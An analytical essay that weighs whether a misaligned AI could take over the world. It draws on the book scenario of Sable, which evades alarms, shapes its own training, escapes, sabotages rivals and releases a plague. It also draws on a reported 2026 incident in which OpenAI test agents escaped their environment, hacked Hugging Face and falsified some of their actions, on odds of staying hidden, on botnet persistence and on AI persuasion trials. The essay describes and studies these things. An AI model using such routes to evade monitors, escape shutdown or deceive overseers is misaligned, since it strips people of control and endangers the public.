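A company called Galvanic trains an AI named Sable and tests it overnight on hard mathematical problems, using 200,000 GPUs, the chips that run AI models. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a set of notes to a video version of the story, quotes the book's estimate that a person would need 14,000 years to think as much as Sable does in those 16 hours, even if each of Sable's thoughts is worth only one word. Sable uses much of the night to learn and to improve its way of thinking. Its thinking changes so much that Galvanic's alarms, designed to detect escape plans, no longer recognise it.

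Sable also knows that Galvanic will train it further, to strengthen whatever thinking led to correct answers. It therefore repeats certain thoughts while it solves problems, and the company unknowingly builds them into every later copy. SuperSummary's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a study guide, retells the whole plot, which runs roughly as follows:

| Stage | What Sable needs | Who might notice | How it avoids being stopped |
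|---|---|---|---|
| Overnight test | A way to pass its aims to later copies | Galvanic's engineers and alarms | It thinks in a form the alarms miss, and leaves a famous theorem unproved to avoid attention |
| Escape | A copy of its own weights (the numbers that make up the model) and 2,000 GPUs | Galvanic's security staff, victims of theft | It has several ways to get each |
| Growth, two months | Money, helpers, influence and a presence among the public | Galvanic, the police, people it deals with | It alters logs and works through human fronts |
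| Sabotage, beginning three months later | No rival AI | Competing companies, intelligence agencies | The damage looks like accidents, scandals or human hacking |
| Plague | Access to a biology laboratory | Laboratory staff, health authorities | A researcher takes the blame |
| Dependence | Robots to replace human workers | Everyone | People need the cures that Sable designs |
| Self-improvement | A full understanding of its own mind | The remaining people | It no longer needs their cooperation |

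Secrecy matters most before the plague. After that, anyone can see that Sable's role is growing, but people devote every GPU in the world to running it because it designs a personal cure for each patient. After six months, a tenth of humanity has died, and the shortage of workers ends all resistance to automation. This is an extreme version of the problem Karnofsky described, in which the owners of an AI would lose too much by switching it off.

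The order of events differs from Bostrom's scenario, in which the AI becomes superintelligent first and then prepares in secret. Sable tries to improve itself soon after it escapes, but finds that further training would change its goals, so it stays at roughly the same level until a breakthrough three years after it left the laboratory. For most of the story, an AI with a limited lead wins by using what people give it. Galvanic sells it to large companies and releases a smaller version, Sable-mini, to the public, and the world later hands over its computers. The story illustrates the claim that intelligence is enough when people also provide resources. It is much less informative about an AI that starts out confined to one closely watched machine.

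### How literally the authors mean it

Yudkowsky and Soares say on the book's website, in *Resources for Part II*, that the scenario "isn't a prediction". Each of their choices may be plausible, but all of them together are unlikely to come true. Ten independent details that are each 80% likely, for example, have only an 11% chance of all being right. The only part they present as a prediction is that humanity loses. They argue that many different paths lead to that outcome, and in *Why did you pick this setup?* they say that their case rests on the arguments in the first part of the book, not on the story.

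They also say they made the story harder for the AI than it had to be. According to *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, they chose an especially slow and comprehensible route, and could have had Galvanic simply tell Sable to improve itself as much as possible. *Why is Galvanic depicted as being fairly careful?* explains that they gave Galvanic AI supervisors and honeypots (fake opportunities to misbehave, set as traps) so that readers would not attribute Sable's success to cynicism about AI companies.

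Kraus (2025) disagrees about Galvanic in his Lawfare review, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. He objects that the company does no real safety testing, that hundreds of business customers use Sable just as uncritically, and that the story's world has no meaningful AI regulation. Both descriptions are partly right. Galvanic takes precautions while training Sable, but it releases the model within days, even though Sable thinks in a new language that nobody there can read.

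*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* objects more broadly that the book uses parables and the Sable story in place of evidence. If the conclusion stands whenever a detail of the story turns out to be wrong, the details can't support it either. The story is still useful for working out what a takeover would require, because telling it means saying where the computers, money and workers come from.

### Marcus on war and resistance

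Gary Marcus reviewed the book for the Times Literary Supplement in 2025. Introducing the review in *If Anyone Builds It, Does Everybody Die?*, he placed the truth somewhere between the views of Max Tegmark, who had called it the most important book of the decade, and the New York Times, which had compared it to Scientology. He returned to the book after Coxon's warning, in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), and praised it as entertaining science fiction and as a call to take the risks seriously, but found its account of how AI would exterminate people weak and unconvincing.

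Marcus supposes, for the sake of argument, that machines want to take over, that they are superintelligent and that nobody can unplug them. Even then, he argues, someone has to explain how this leads to everyone's death, and he has never seen a pessimist do so with any sophistication. He says that pessimists imagine a war between people and machines without knowing anything about how war works, and that they constantly underestimate humanity. In an earlier essay, Marcus pointed out that people are resourceful and live all over the globe. COVID-19 killed about one person in a thousand, and he doubts that even a nuclear war would kill everyone.

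His objection is most convincing against the claim of extinction. In the last stage, the superintelligence builds self-copying molecular machines within about a week, then lets its fusion reactors heat the Earth until the oceans boil. Building the machines that quickly means skipping most of the experiments they would seem to require. But Sable has effectively taken over before then. By the time robots run the factories and the survivors depend on it for treatment, it could control the world without killing anyone else. To show that the takeover would fail, a critic has to find a flaw earlier in the story.

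The point about war applies to those earlier stages too, though less directly. Sable avoids open war, which is sensible for a side without an army, but its opponents hardly adapt. People at war move to backup systems, disperse, change their codes and keep fighting after terrible losses. Sable cannot get into some military AI laboratories because their networks are not connected to the outside, so the story contains people with the equipment and motive to investigate. Nine-tenths of humanity is still alive six months into the plague. Kraus notes that nobody ever suspects an autonomous AI, which he finds unrealistic even today and seriously implausible in a world whose AI systems are as good as Sable.

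To resist, however, people need to know who their enemy is. The people of Tenochtitlan could see the Spaniards they were fighting. In the book, Sable also provides the treatment that millions of patients depend on, so a government that suspected it would have to decide whether to cut off that treatment without proof. Marcus may be right that people would fight hard, but Sable's plan is designed to make fighting it look like the more dangerous choice.

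In Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus*, Josh Marshall agrees with Marcus that most pessimists inside AI companies know very little about the fields they expect the catastrophe to come from. They may still be right, but this is a good reason to have military planners and epidemiologists check each step, because a plan can look easy to someone who has never carried out anything like it.

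### The odds of staying hidden

Suppose a plan has n steps, and each has an independent chance d of exposing it. The plan stays hidden with probability (1 − d)^n. For 20 steps, this is about 36% if d is 5%, and 12% if d is 10%. An AI would have to keep the risk at each of the 20 steps to about 3.4% for an even chance of finishing in secret, and to about 0.5% for a 90% chance. On a rough count, Sable takes a dozen risky steps up to the release of the virus, so with a 5% risk at each step it would have a 54% chance of getting that far undetected.

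Several of these steps go on for months. Sable-mini befriends lonely people, does freelance work under false identities and supplies criminals with tools. For these activities, it makes more sense to estimate the risk of detection per day. At 1% a day, an operation lasting 150 days stays hidden 22% of the time. At 0.1% a day, the figure is 86%. The outcome depends almost entirely on the daily risk, which nobody can determine from a story, though the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in 2026 gives some evidence about how long such activity can go unnoticed.

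The formula can give the wrong answer because the risks are not independent. Suppose d averages 5% because there is a 50% chance that the defenders' monitoring cannot detect the AI's activity at all, and a 50% chance that it works and catches each step 10% of the time. The chance that 20 steps stay hidden is then 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 12%, or 56%, compared with 36% for independent risks. Sable benefits from this kind of correlation, since one change in its way of thinking defeats all the alarms together.

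Correlation can also help the defenders. The formula leaves out the chance that a step is discovered after it is over, but thefts and altered logs leave traces. An investigator who becomes suspicious at step 15 may uncover steps 3 to 14, and will watch step 16 more closely.

A capable planner would also pick quiet steps and switch methods when one failed. Sable has several ways to steal its weights, including hacking and hiding the data in ordinary file transfers. If three methods each work half the time, independently, at least one of them works 87.5% of the time. A plan with ten such steps succeeds 26% of the time, compared with 0.1% if each step has only one method. But every extra method the AI tries is another chance for someone to notice. The AI also has to know what people are watching, and honeypots make this harder because the option that looks quietest may be the trap.

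Noticing a step is also not enough to stop the plan. Someone has to see that something is wrong, realise that an AI is responsible and respond effectively. Suppose people notice a step 10% of the time, blame an AI in a third of those cases, and respond effectively in half of the cases where they blame an AI. Each step then has a 1.7% chance of ending the plan, and a plan of 20 steps survives 71% of the time. These numbers are invented, but they show how an AI could succeed even if people repeatedly noticed its steps.

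*Warning shots for AI existential risk*, an analysis of which disasters might lead people to restrict AI, argues that the cause of a pandemic may be especially hard to find. Scientists still disagree about the origin of COVID-19, and a new virus might carry no sign that an AI helped design it. Even if an AI company kept the relevant conversations, it might not want to reveal them, and a careful attacker could spread the work over many accounts.

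Cyberattacks are easier to attribute. The same analysis describes a breach of nine Mexican government agencies in which the code changed so quickly that AI agents were clearly at work. This supports Kraus's complaint that the intelligence agencies in the story detect Sable's attacks but always blame human hackers. Still, AI agents now carry out attacks for human criminals and governments, so an agency that recognised an AI's work might reasonably spend weeks looking for the person who gave it orders, even if no such person existed.

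### The odds over many attempts

Although the odds of keeping a plan secret favour the defenders, repeated attempts make a takeover more likely. If k attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p at 1% and k at 100, this is about 63%. The attempts might come from different companies' models, or from successive versions of the same one.

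This calculation also goes wrong if the attempts share a requirement. Suppose every plan requires an AI to run factories without human workers, and there is only a 5% chance that this is possible in the period that matters. If it is possible, each attempt succeeds 20% of the time. Each attempt still has an overall chance of 1%, but the chance that at least one of the hundred succeeds is only about 5%, because they all fail if the factories cannot run without people. The argument that many paths lead to the same ending has the same weakness, since extra paths add little to the probability if they all depend on one doubtful step.

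Early failures can also warn the defenders. If each attempt has a chance p of succeeding and a chance q of failing in a way that leads people to prevent all later ones, then with unlimited attempts the chance that one eventually succeeds is p / (p + q). When p is 1% and q is 10%, that chance is only 9%. When q is 0.5%, it rises to 67% with unlimited attempts, or to about 52% if only a hundred AIs try.

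The first attempts are likely to be poor. Suppose a hundred AIs each estimate how many years they need to prepare. The right answer is ten, and their estimates vary around it with a standard deviation of two. The most optimistic AI will typically move after about five years, long before it is ready. An AI that understood this might still attack early, because it could expect a less careful one to alert everybody by attacking first.

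Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that such failures would help much. In *Will there be warning shots?*, they argue that a superintelligence would not make a clumsy first attempt, so any warning would have to come from a much weaker AI. People could draw the wrong lesson from it. For example, if a terrorist used AI to cause a pandemic, AI companies might say the world needed better AI to defend itself. They point out that AIs have already lied to their developers and tried to escape in laboratory tests, and that most people were unconcerned. They also note that governments did not ban the riskiest virus research after COVID-19, even though a laboratory leak remained a possible cause.

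*Warning shots for AI existential risk* reaches a similar conclusion. An event produces a strong response only if it is sudden and surprising, people attribute it to AI, and it turns them against further development. The 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline caused fuel shortages and panic buying in the United States, but people have since become used to cyberattacks. The usual response to attacks that use AI is to buy more AI for defence.

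Both sources discuss whether a failure would lead governments to halt the development of superintelligence. Less drastic responses would also lower p for later attempts, even without a treaty. After a theft of model weights, companies can improve their security, and after a suspicious order, a laboratory can check its customers more carefully. Kraus points out that people could make takeover harder at each obstacle in Sable's path. But later AIs would be more capable and could also read about the failures, so whether p rises or falls over time depends on whether people or AIs learn faster.

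### Predicting a win without predicting the moves

Yudkowsky and Soares would say that doubts about particular steps miss the point. In a passage that SuperSummary quotes, they write that nobody can predict which moves Stockfish will make, but "That you will lose is, ultimately, an easy call". The inference is legitimate, because the Elo formula, which doesn't require predicting any moves, gives an amateur almost no chance against Stockfish.

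That forecast is reliable because it is based on a huge number of past games, played under fixed rules by opponents who started with equal material. *When do brains beat brawn in chess* also includes an easy forecast in the other direction, since its author could obviously beat Stockfish if the engine had only a king. Here too we can predict the winner without predicting the moves. The two forecasts differ because the starting positions differ, so a forecast about AI depends on how strong the AI's starting position is. The two sides disagree about that, and a large gap in intelligence does not settle it.

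People have never competed against a superintelligence, so no rating can be calculated from past contests. Yudkowsky and Soares instead compare humanity to a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing a modern army. The modern army would predictably win, but with weapons that took nearly two centuries of industry to develop. The comparison fits an AI that already has better weapons, but it provides little evidence about whether an AI could get them.

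Being smarter also helps much more with some kinds of victory than with others. A reader of The Argument's review points out that people want to be rid of *Anopheles gambiae*, a mosquito that carries malaria, but are nowhere near exterminating it despite being far more intelligent. People haven't used every means available, partly because they care about the side effects. Still, the example shows that a species can dominate the planet without being able to wipe out a much less intelligent one, which fits Marcus's doubts about extinction better than doubts about takeover.

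A comment on *When do brains beat brawn in chess* argues that because the real world is chaotic, greater intelligence may help only on average over a long time, and might not decide a single contest for control of the world. A brilliant meteorologist can hardly predict the weather on a given day next year better than anyone else. But the comment adds that controlling the planet's weather might take fewer resources than predicting it a year ahead, which weakens the argument. A pilot can land without forecasting every gust. Similarly, an AI that could watch the results of its actions and adjust would need much less foresight, as long as its first mistakes didn't expose it.

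## OpenAI's agents and the attack on Hugging Face in 2026

In the story of Sable, an AI spends months gaining computers, money and secrets by hacking, while its victims look for human culprits. In the summer of 2026, real but much less capable AI agents did a small part of this. While OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack, agents left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. They were trying to pass the test, not to seize power. The incident is still the best available measure of how much access AI agents can gain by hacking, and how long that access lasts.

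### From a note in May to an attack in July

OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published on 26 August, which reports an investigation by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the safety group Redwood Research. About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

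The unplanned communication had begun two months before the attack. The main events, according to the investigation and the technical report that OpenAI published on the same day, were these:

| Date | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | One left a note asking other agents for a missing file | |
| Late May | They exchanged messages and reached the internet | An OpenAI team noticed, but the leaders who later handled the July outage did not know what it meant |
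| 26–27 June | They took control of an internal software service | An alert went off, and on-call staff advised that the test could continue |
| 4–6 July | Their traffic caused an outage of that service | OpenAI took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and rebuilt it |
| 8 July | They reached the internet again and found a new way to communicate | OpenAI had resumed its tests the day before |
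| 11–13 July | They broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and locked them out |
| 16 July | | Hugging Face disclosed the attack |
| 19–20 July | They gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | An alert led OpenAI to investigate and recognise its own role |

The agents gained administrator-level access to several of Hugging Face's clusters (groups of linked computers) less than 13 hours after they were first able to run commands on one of its servers. They ran code on 41 servers, downloaded four private code repositories and collected passwords and keys for other services.

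The damage was small compared with that access. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets that its users download. If the agents had altered those, they might have reached many other organisations at once.

### Why recognition took ten weeks

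OpenAI recognised its role 69 days after the first note. One case can't establish a rate, but this one would suggest a daily risk of discovery of about 1.5%, near the higher of the two rates in the calculation about Sable. But people at OpenAI noticed something wrong in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July. Each time they saw part of the activity and either let it continue or repaired the part they had seen. The agents were supposed to be hacking, so signs of an attack probably looked more normal than they would have elsewhere.

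Hugging Face reacted much faster, locking the agents out about two days after they first extracted data from its servers, even though the attack took place over a weekend. Its monitoring system uses AI to sort important warnings from routine ones. When staff asked commercial AI models to help analyse the attack, the requests were blocked by the models' safety filters, which could not distinguish investigators from attackers. The company instead used GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than days.

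Hugging Face also knew its attacker was an autonomous AI system. That supports Kraus's complaint that the intelligence agencies in the Sable story are unrealistically slow to suspect an AI. But the company did not know whose AI it was, and reported the attack to law enforcement. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer, to ask whether the attacker had taken any of OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files their own agents had stored. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because of the attack, which helped the companies realise they were investigating the same incident.

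Even with OpenAI's cooperation, it was hard to work out what had happened. The outside investigators spent six days at the company and used about $400,000 of computing to analyse about 1,300 agent transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They had to use GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, for much of the reading, and could not rule out that it had misled them. About 7% of the transcripts contained actions that the agents had falsified. All the falsifications that Wijk and colleagues found were small and obvious tests, but more careful ones would have been harder to find.

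Some experts attribute the attack more to OpenAI's carelessness than to the agents' ability. In ABC News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026), the computer scientist Vishal Misra called the security of the test environment "extremely lax". Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who advises OpenAI on risk, called the attack an example of negligence.

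OpenAI had reduced its safeguards to measure the models' full hacking ability. The filters that block dangerous hacking were off, and so was the system that reads models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. But OpenAI improved that monitoring knowing what the agents had done, so this test makes it look better than it is.

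OpenAI also found that its models attacked outside systems less than a hundredth as often when given the instructions that ordinary customers' agents receive. That result measures how often the models tried to attack, so it has little bearing on what a misaligned AI could do if it were determined to. The monitoring result is more relevant, because monitoring might still stop an AI that ignores its instructions.

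The ten weeks may also understate how long such activity can stay hidden. Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’* that outside researchers discovered in September that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI systems had left about 18,000 posts on a little-used German wiki. Researchers then found at least ten more websites that OpenAI's agents had used to communicate. Nobody knows how many cases remain undiscovered, and those found are likely to be the less careful ones.

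### How the agents lost their access

At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably shut them down, and found no sign that the agents had expected it. Activity had already fallen sharply by the time Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents. The agents controlled machines at other organisations, but the models ran on OpenAI's hardware, so OpenAI could stop them at any time.

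Repairing individual flaws was much less effective. OpenAI repaired flaws on 5 and 6 July, but by 8 July the agents were back on the internet through a previously unknown flaw. On 19 July, agents running on a different research model found stolen keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access. Access gained by one AI can therefore be used by a different AI after the first is gone.

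OpenAI ended the activity by stopping the tests, removing 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, rebuilding the affected systems and shutting down the research models. It reported on 23 July that it had shut down everything running on that family of models, then found one more version still running and shut it down on 29 July. No one has found that the agents kept any lasting access. But OpenAI took six extra days to find and shut down a model on its own computers, and finding copies on other people's computers would be much harder.

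The incident also offers some evidence on Karnofsky's argument that AIs could win through numbers. Copies that were supposed to be isolated found one another, divided up the work and made progress that Wijk and colleagues doubt a single agent could have matched. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack quickly joined it. But agents also got in each other's way, some refused to take part, and a few took destructive steps to stop others from transferring private data.

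The large number of agents also made them easier to detect. Their traffic caused the outage of 4 July, and their messages gave investigators a detailed record. A smaller group would have produced less traffic and fewer messages, but might not have got as far.

As a test of whether intelligence is enough, the incident falls between the strong claim and the weaker one. The agents escaped an environment meant to confine them, even though they were well short of superintelligence. But OpenAI had given them a great deal of computing power and a connection to shared software, with little supervision, and they also used passwords that people had carelessly left exposed on the internet. The failure of one leading company's confinement practices in 2026 is worrying, but nobody has tested these agents against a closely watched machine with a single text channel.

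### Amodei's warning about a botnet

On 12 September 2026, Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. In a passage that Franzen quotes, he worried that a swarm of agents like this one might be able to take over the whole internet in six months to a year, and hold it with a "persistent botnet". A botnet is a network of hijacked machines that an attacker controls remotely, usually without their owners' knowledge. Amodei thought it might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and the damage could grow as AI became more powerful without adequate safeguards.

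The period he named runs from March to September 2027. If 2027 passes without such damage, that would not prove him wrong, because he wrote about what a swarm could do, and developers might contain a swarm that had the ability. The world economy produces roughly $300 billion a day, so his damage estimate of hundreds of billions of dollars equals a day or a few days of output. That would be an extraordinary disaster, but far less serious than losing control of the world.

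Existing botnets are tiny compared with the internet. 凤凰网's *阿莫迪所说的“僵尸网络”到底有多恐怖？* (2026), a Chinese explainer prompted by the warning, notes that the Mirai botnet infected more than 65,000 devices on its first day in 2016 and peaked at over 600,000. In March 2026, the United States, Germany and Canada acted against four botnets that together had infected more than three million devices, mostly cameras, video recorders and Wi-Fi routers. If about 20 billion devices are online, that is about 0.015% of them.

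In *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, Sabin (2026) collected security specialists' replies to Amodei. Numa Dhamani of iVerify considered a takeover of the entire internet nearly impossible because the internet consists of many different networks and technologies, and said it would be more useful to ask what "take over" means in practice. Greg Notch of Expel called the idea of a malicious swarm "far-fetched" and complained that people can invent endless plots if they don't have to show how one step leads to the next. Notch's complaint is fair, because Amodei had given few details of how the takeover would happen.

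Others thought that the danger did not depend on reaching every machine. Rahul Madduluri of Doppel said that persistent swarms could already do many billions of dollars in damage, and that breaking into a few widely used software suppliers would be enough for a global effect. A faulty update from one security firm had such an effect by accident in 2024, when it grounded flights and disrupted hospitals, banks and government offices. Microsoft estimated that the update had crashed 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of those running Windows.

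Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, pointed out that an ordinary botnet costs little to run, whereas a swarm of AI agents needs models and computing power. Companies that sell access to models can watch for attackers and cut them off. Attackers who use downloadable models can't be cut off this way, but they still have to pay for computing. Lee called this "a clear leash".

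The need for computing does constrain an AI, but the cost of that computing is only a weak constraint. At the price used earlier for a copy of Fable 5.2, 700 copies would cost about $44 million a year, less than 1% of what the Binance thieves took. A few hundred agents could also direct a very large botnet, because simple software can keep control of a machine once an agent has broken into it.

### Whether one attacker could reach everything

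Diversity protects the internet because a flaw in one product opens only the machines that use it. An attacker who knows many flaws can get around this. Suppose each new flaw opens a random 1% of all machines. A hundred flaws would then open 63% of them, and 300 would open 95%. These numbers are invented, and real flaws overlap, so many would open the same badly maintained machines and leave others untouched. Still, diversity offers less protection as new flaws become easier to find, and OpenAI's agents found several within weeks.

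Some software is also so common that a single flaw affects much of the internet. In November 2021, Alibaba Cloud's security team privately told the developers of Log4j, a free tool that a vast number of programs use to keep records of what they do, about a critical flaw in it. The flaw, known as Log4Shell, became public in December, and attackers around the world tried to exploit it within hours.

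The government of Quebec shut down nearly 4,000 of its websites as a precaution while it looked for the flaw. Attackers broke into some organisations, but the US Cyber Safety Review Board found in 2022 that they had exploited Log4Shell less than many experts had predicted. The board knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure that used it.

The defenders had an important advantage because the people who reported the flaw wanted the developers to fix it. An attacker who used AI to find a similar flaw could keep it secret. The attackers in 2021 also had no AI agents to turn each break-in into wider access, and careful intruders may have gone unnoticed. The case still counts against the idea that a serious flaw in very common software leads almost automatically to control of the internet.

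In September 2026, researchers at Google and Anthropic described several new cases of criminals and government hackers using swarms of AI agents to automate attacks. Sabin concludes that AI is making cyberattacks faster, cheaper and more capable, but that defenders already know the tactics well.

In several cases, Anthropic saw attackers switch to downloadable models after they ran into Claude's safeguards. Such models are weaker than the best private ones, so these cases are better evidence of the present threat than of the one Amodei expects. OpenAI similarly concluded that its own, much stronger agents do not change the basic rules of breaking into computers. It still recommends limiting each program's permissions, separating networks and checking identities strictly, but warns that no single control is fully reliable and that agents can quickly find one mistake in an otherwise well-protected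 system.

Known defences help only where people use them. Many organisations are slow to install updates, and owners of old cameras and routers may never install them. An attacker could therefore hijack a large part of the internet with familiar methods, but might still fail to breach the best-defended systems, which matter most for a takeover.

### Keeping hold of hijacked machines

A simple model from the study of epidemics shows when a botnet can survive people's efforts to remove it. Suppose that each hijacked machine would infect β others a day if all the others were clean, and that defenders clean a share γ of the hijacked machines each day. If β is larger than γ, the hijacked share of the network settles at 1 − γ/β. Otherwise it falls to zero. With β at 0.5 and γ at 0.1, the botnet settles at 80% of machines. If defenders clean 40% a day instead of 10%, it settles at 20%.

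The model assumes that an attacker can infect a cleaned machine again. If repairs close the flaw for good, the botnet lasts only as long as the attacker finds new flaws faster than defenders fix them. OpenAI lost such a contest between 5 and 8 July, although it was defending a single service. Defenders can use AI to search for flaws too, as OpenAI did after the incident, and they can often see code that an outsider can't.

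Defenders can also cut links between computers. If they cut enough to reduce β from 0.5 to below 0.1, the botnet in the example dies out even if the rate of cleaning stays the same. Quebec did something similar on a small scale when it took its websites offline in 2021. Cutting links across a whole country would interrupt payments, deliveries, hospital records and telephone calls, so a government might hesitate for a long time. An attacker could exploit this by keeping the botnet quiet enough that disconnection always seemed worse than waiting.

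After an attack on the whole internet, repair would also be harder than it was for Hugging Face. The company could rebuild its servers with clean software, bring in outside specialists and communicate over networks that the agents did not control. If the same intruder were present everywhere, defenders would need software stored offline, backups from before the intrusion, and a way to send each other instructions that the intruder could not forge. After the 2024 accident, nearly all the affected computers were working again within two weeks, but technicians knew the cause and nobody was undoing their repairs.

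However, the AI's copies would need the same data centres, electricity and network connections as everyone else, and people would still maintain them. If the AI shut down the power grid, its own machines would stop once their backup generators ran out of fuel. It would have to damage human systems while protecting the ones it used, and the systems it left alone might reveal where it was running. Unlike the AI, people could survive without computers, although many might die if food and medicine stopped arriving.

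Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from new technology, described to ABC News how an AI might escape the off switch that ended the July attack. It could rent computers from a cloud company, where its developer could no longer turn it off. Whoever paid the bill might not know it was there. The cloud company could still stop it once someone identified the right machines, so the AI would need copies with several providers in case one shut it down.

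### What control of computers provides

Hacking can bring an AI money, secrets, disruption and computing power. Money is the most flexible of these, though the Binance theft showed how hard it is to spend a very large stolen sum. Secrets can be worth more than money if they give the AI leverage over an official or access to other systems. But many secrets, such as passwords, soon lose their value because their owners replace them. On 13 July, one of OpenAI's agents told other agents that its Hugging Face key was no longer valid.

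A botnet's computing power depends on the devices in it. If a hijacked camera or router can perform ten billion operations a second, three million of them would match about 30 of the data-centre chips assumed earlier, which could run about 300 copies of an AI on Karnofsky's figures. But the slow connections between the devices would waste most of that power. A botnet of household devices can overwhelm websites with traffic, but it can't run many copies of an advanced AI. To do that, the AI would have to hijack data centres, whose owners monitor what their expensive chips are doing.

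Pursuing one of these gains can also make an AI lose another. An AI can read an organisation's messages for years if it changes nothing, but if it steals the organisation's money or shuts down its systems, people start looking for the intruder. Disruption is the most visible use of hijacked machines and the most likely to make people disconnect them.

Armies, farms and obedience are much harder to gain by hacking. A hacker might disable a radar, ground aircraft or lock a modern tractor, which would weaken the people who depend on those machines. But the AI would still need soldiers or robots to hold territory, and it would need somebody to repair the tractor and load the lorries to produce food. Automated weapons and factories would reduce this difficulty, because whoever controlled the software would directly control more of the physical world.

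An AI with control of critical systems might try to make people obey it through threats, for example by refusing to restore a city's electricity until officials did what it asked. This could work for a time, as ransom attacks on hospitals and companies sometimes do. But with each threat, people would learn that they had an enemy and have a reason to build systems it couldn't reach. The AI would also need threats that it could carry out without cutting off its own power.

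Deception might work better than threats. The credentials that OpenAI's agents took included some for Hugging Face's internal messaging platform, where an intruder could have written to employees in a colleague's name. With such access, an AI can give orders that seem to come from a manager or commander. People may follow routine orders without checking, but they are more likely to call someone before opening a vault or firing a missile. An AI that controlled the computers could deliver its orders, but people would still have to believe them and act on them.

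## Controlled trials of persuasion by AI

Pessimists often argue that a superintelligence could talk people into giving it whatever it lacked, such as network access, money, a laboratory or an army. If they are right, an AI would need only a text channel, and having to win people's trust would not stop it. Nobody can test a superintelligence, but researchers have run randomised trials with tens of thousands of people to measure how persuasive current AI systems are.

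### The AI-box games

Long before those trials, Yudkowsky devised a role-play for people who thought an AI would be harmless if it could only exchange text with its programmers. One person plays the confined AI and the other a gatekeeper who can release it. They talk in a private chat for at least two hours, and the gatekeeper can win just by refusing. Yudkowsky played the AI twice in 2002, with $10 and then $20 at stake, and both gatekeepers let him out. People later offered him thousands of dollars to try again. He won the first of three more games, lost the next two and stopped, according to a passage quoted in *AI-box experiment*.

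Three wins in five games is surprising, since a gatekeeper only has to keep saying no, and a superintelligence would presumably play better than Yudkowsky. But the rules forbid the players to reveal what happened because, Yudkowsky says, sceptics who read a winning argument would tell themselves they would have resisted it. Outsiders therefore can't judge whether the argument would work on a real guard. A gatekeeper might have opened the box because a win for the AI would make people take the danger more seriously, and a real guard would have no such reason. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

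The rules also remove the defences that a real guard would have. The only gatekeeper may not consult friends, and if the gatekeeper asks for a week to think, the game skips ahead a week. A comment on *i played as ai in ai box and it was generally frustrating*, a post by a player who lost as the AI, suggests that a sensible person facing a real AI would think overnight and ask other smart people. Other rules restrict the AI, which can't pay the gatekeeper or win by a trick.

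### The largest trial

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 AI models on 76,977 adults in the UK. Each participant in the treatment group rated a statement about one of 707 political issues on a scale from 0 to 100, chatted with a model that argued for a set position, and rated the statement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation, and the persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average ratings afterwards. Participants could leave the conversation after two exchanges, but on average they stayed for seven, which took nine minutes.

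The average effect was 9.4 points. The most persuasive standard model, a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, moved opinions by 11.8 points. A month after people talked to GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained.

The trial also measured what made the models more persuasive:

| Change | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing to train the model | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, about the same size but with different final training | 3.5 |
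| An instruction to use facts and evidence, compared with a simple request to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| A second model that picks the most persuasive of several replies (open-source models) | 2.3 |
| Information about the person | 0.4 |

Models that made more checkable claims in a conversation generally persuaded more people, but more of their claims were false. Overall, 81% of claims were accurate. When the researchers told the March version of GPT-4o to use facts, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of methods would move opinions by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed, with about 30% of claims inaccurate.

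The falsehoods don't seem to have caused the persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. An AI might therefore gain little by lying in a short political conversation, although lies could matter much more if it had to hide its identity or goals.

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller set of experiments, in which models argued for one of the two leading candidates in the American, Canadian and Polish elections of 2024 and 2025. The conversations changed people's preferences more than video advertisements usually do. About a third of the effect remained more than a month later, which is close to the figure for GPT-4o. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so the effect did not depend on surprise.

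### AI against champion debaters

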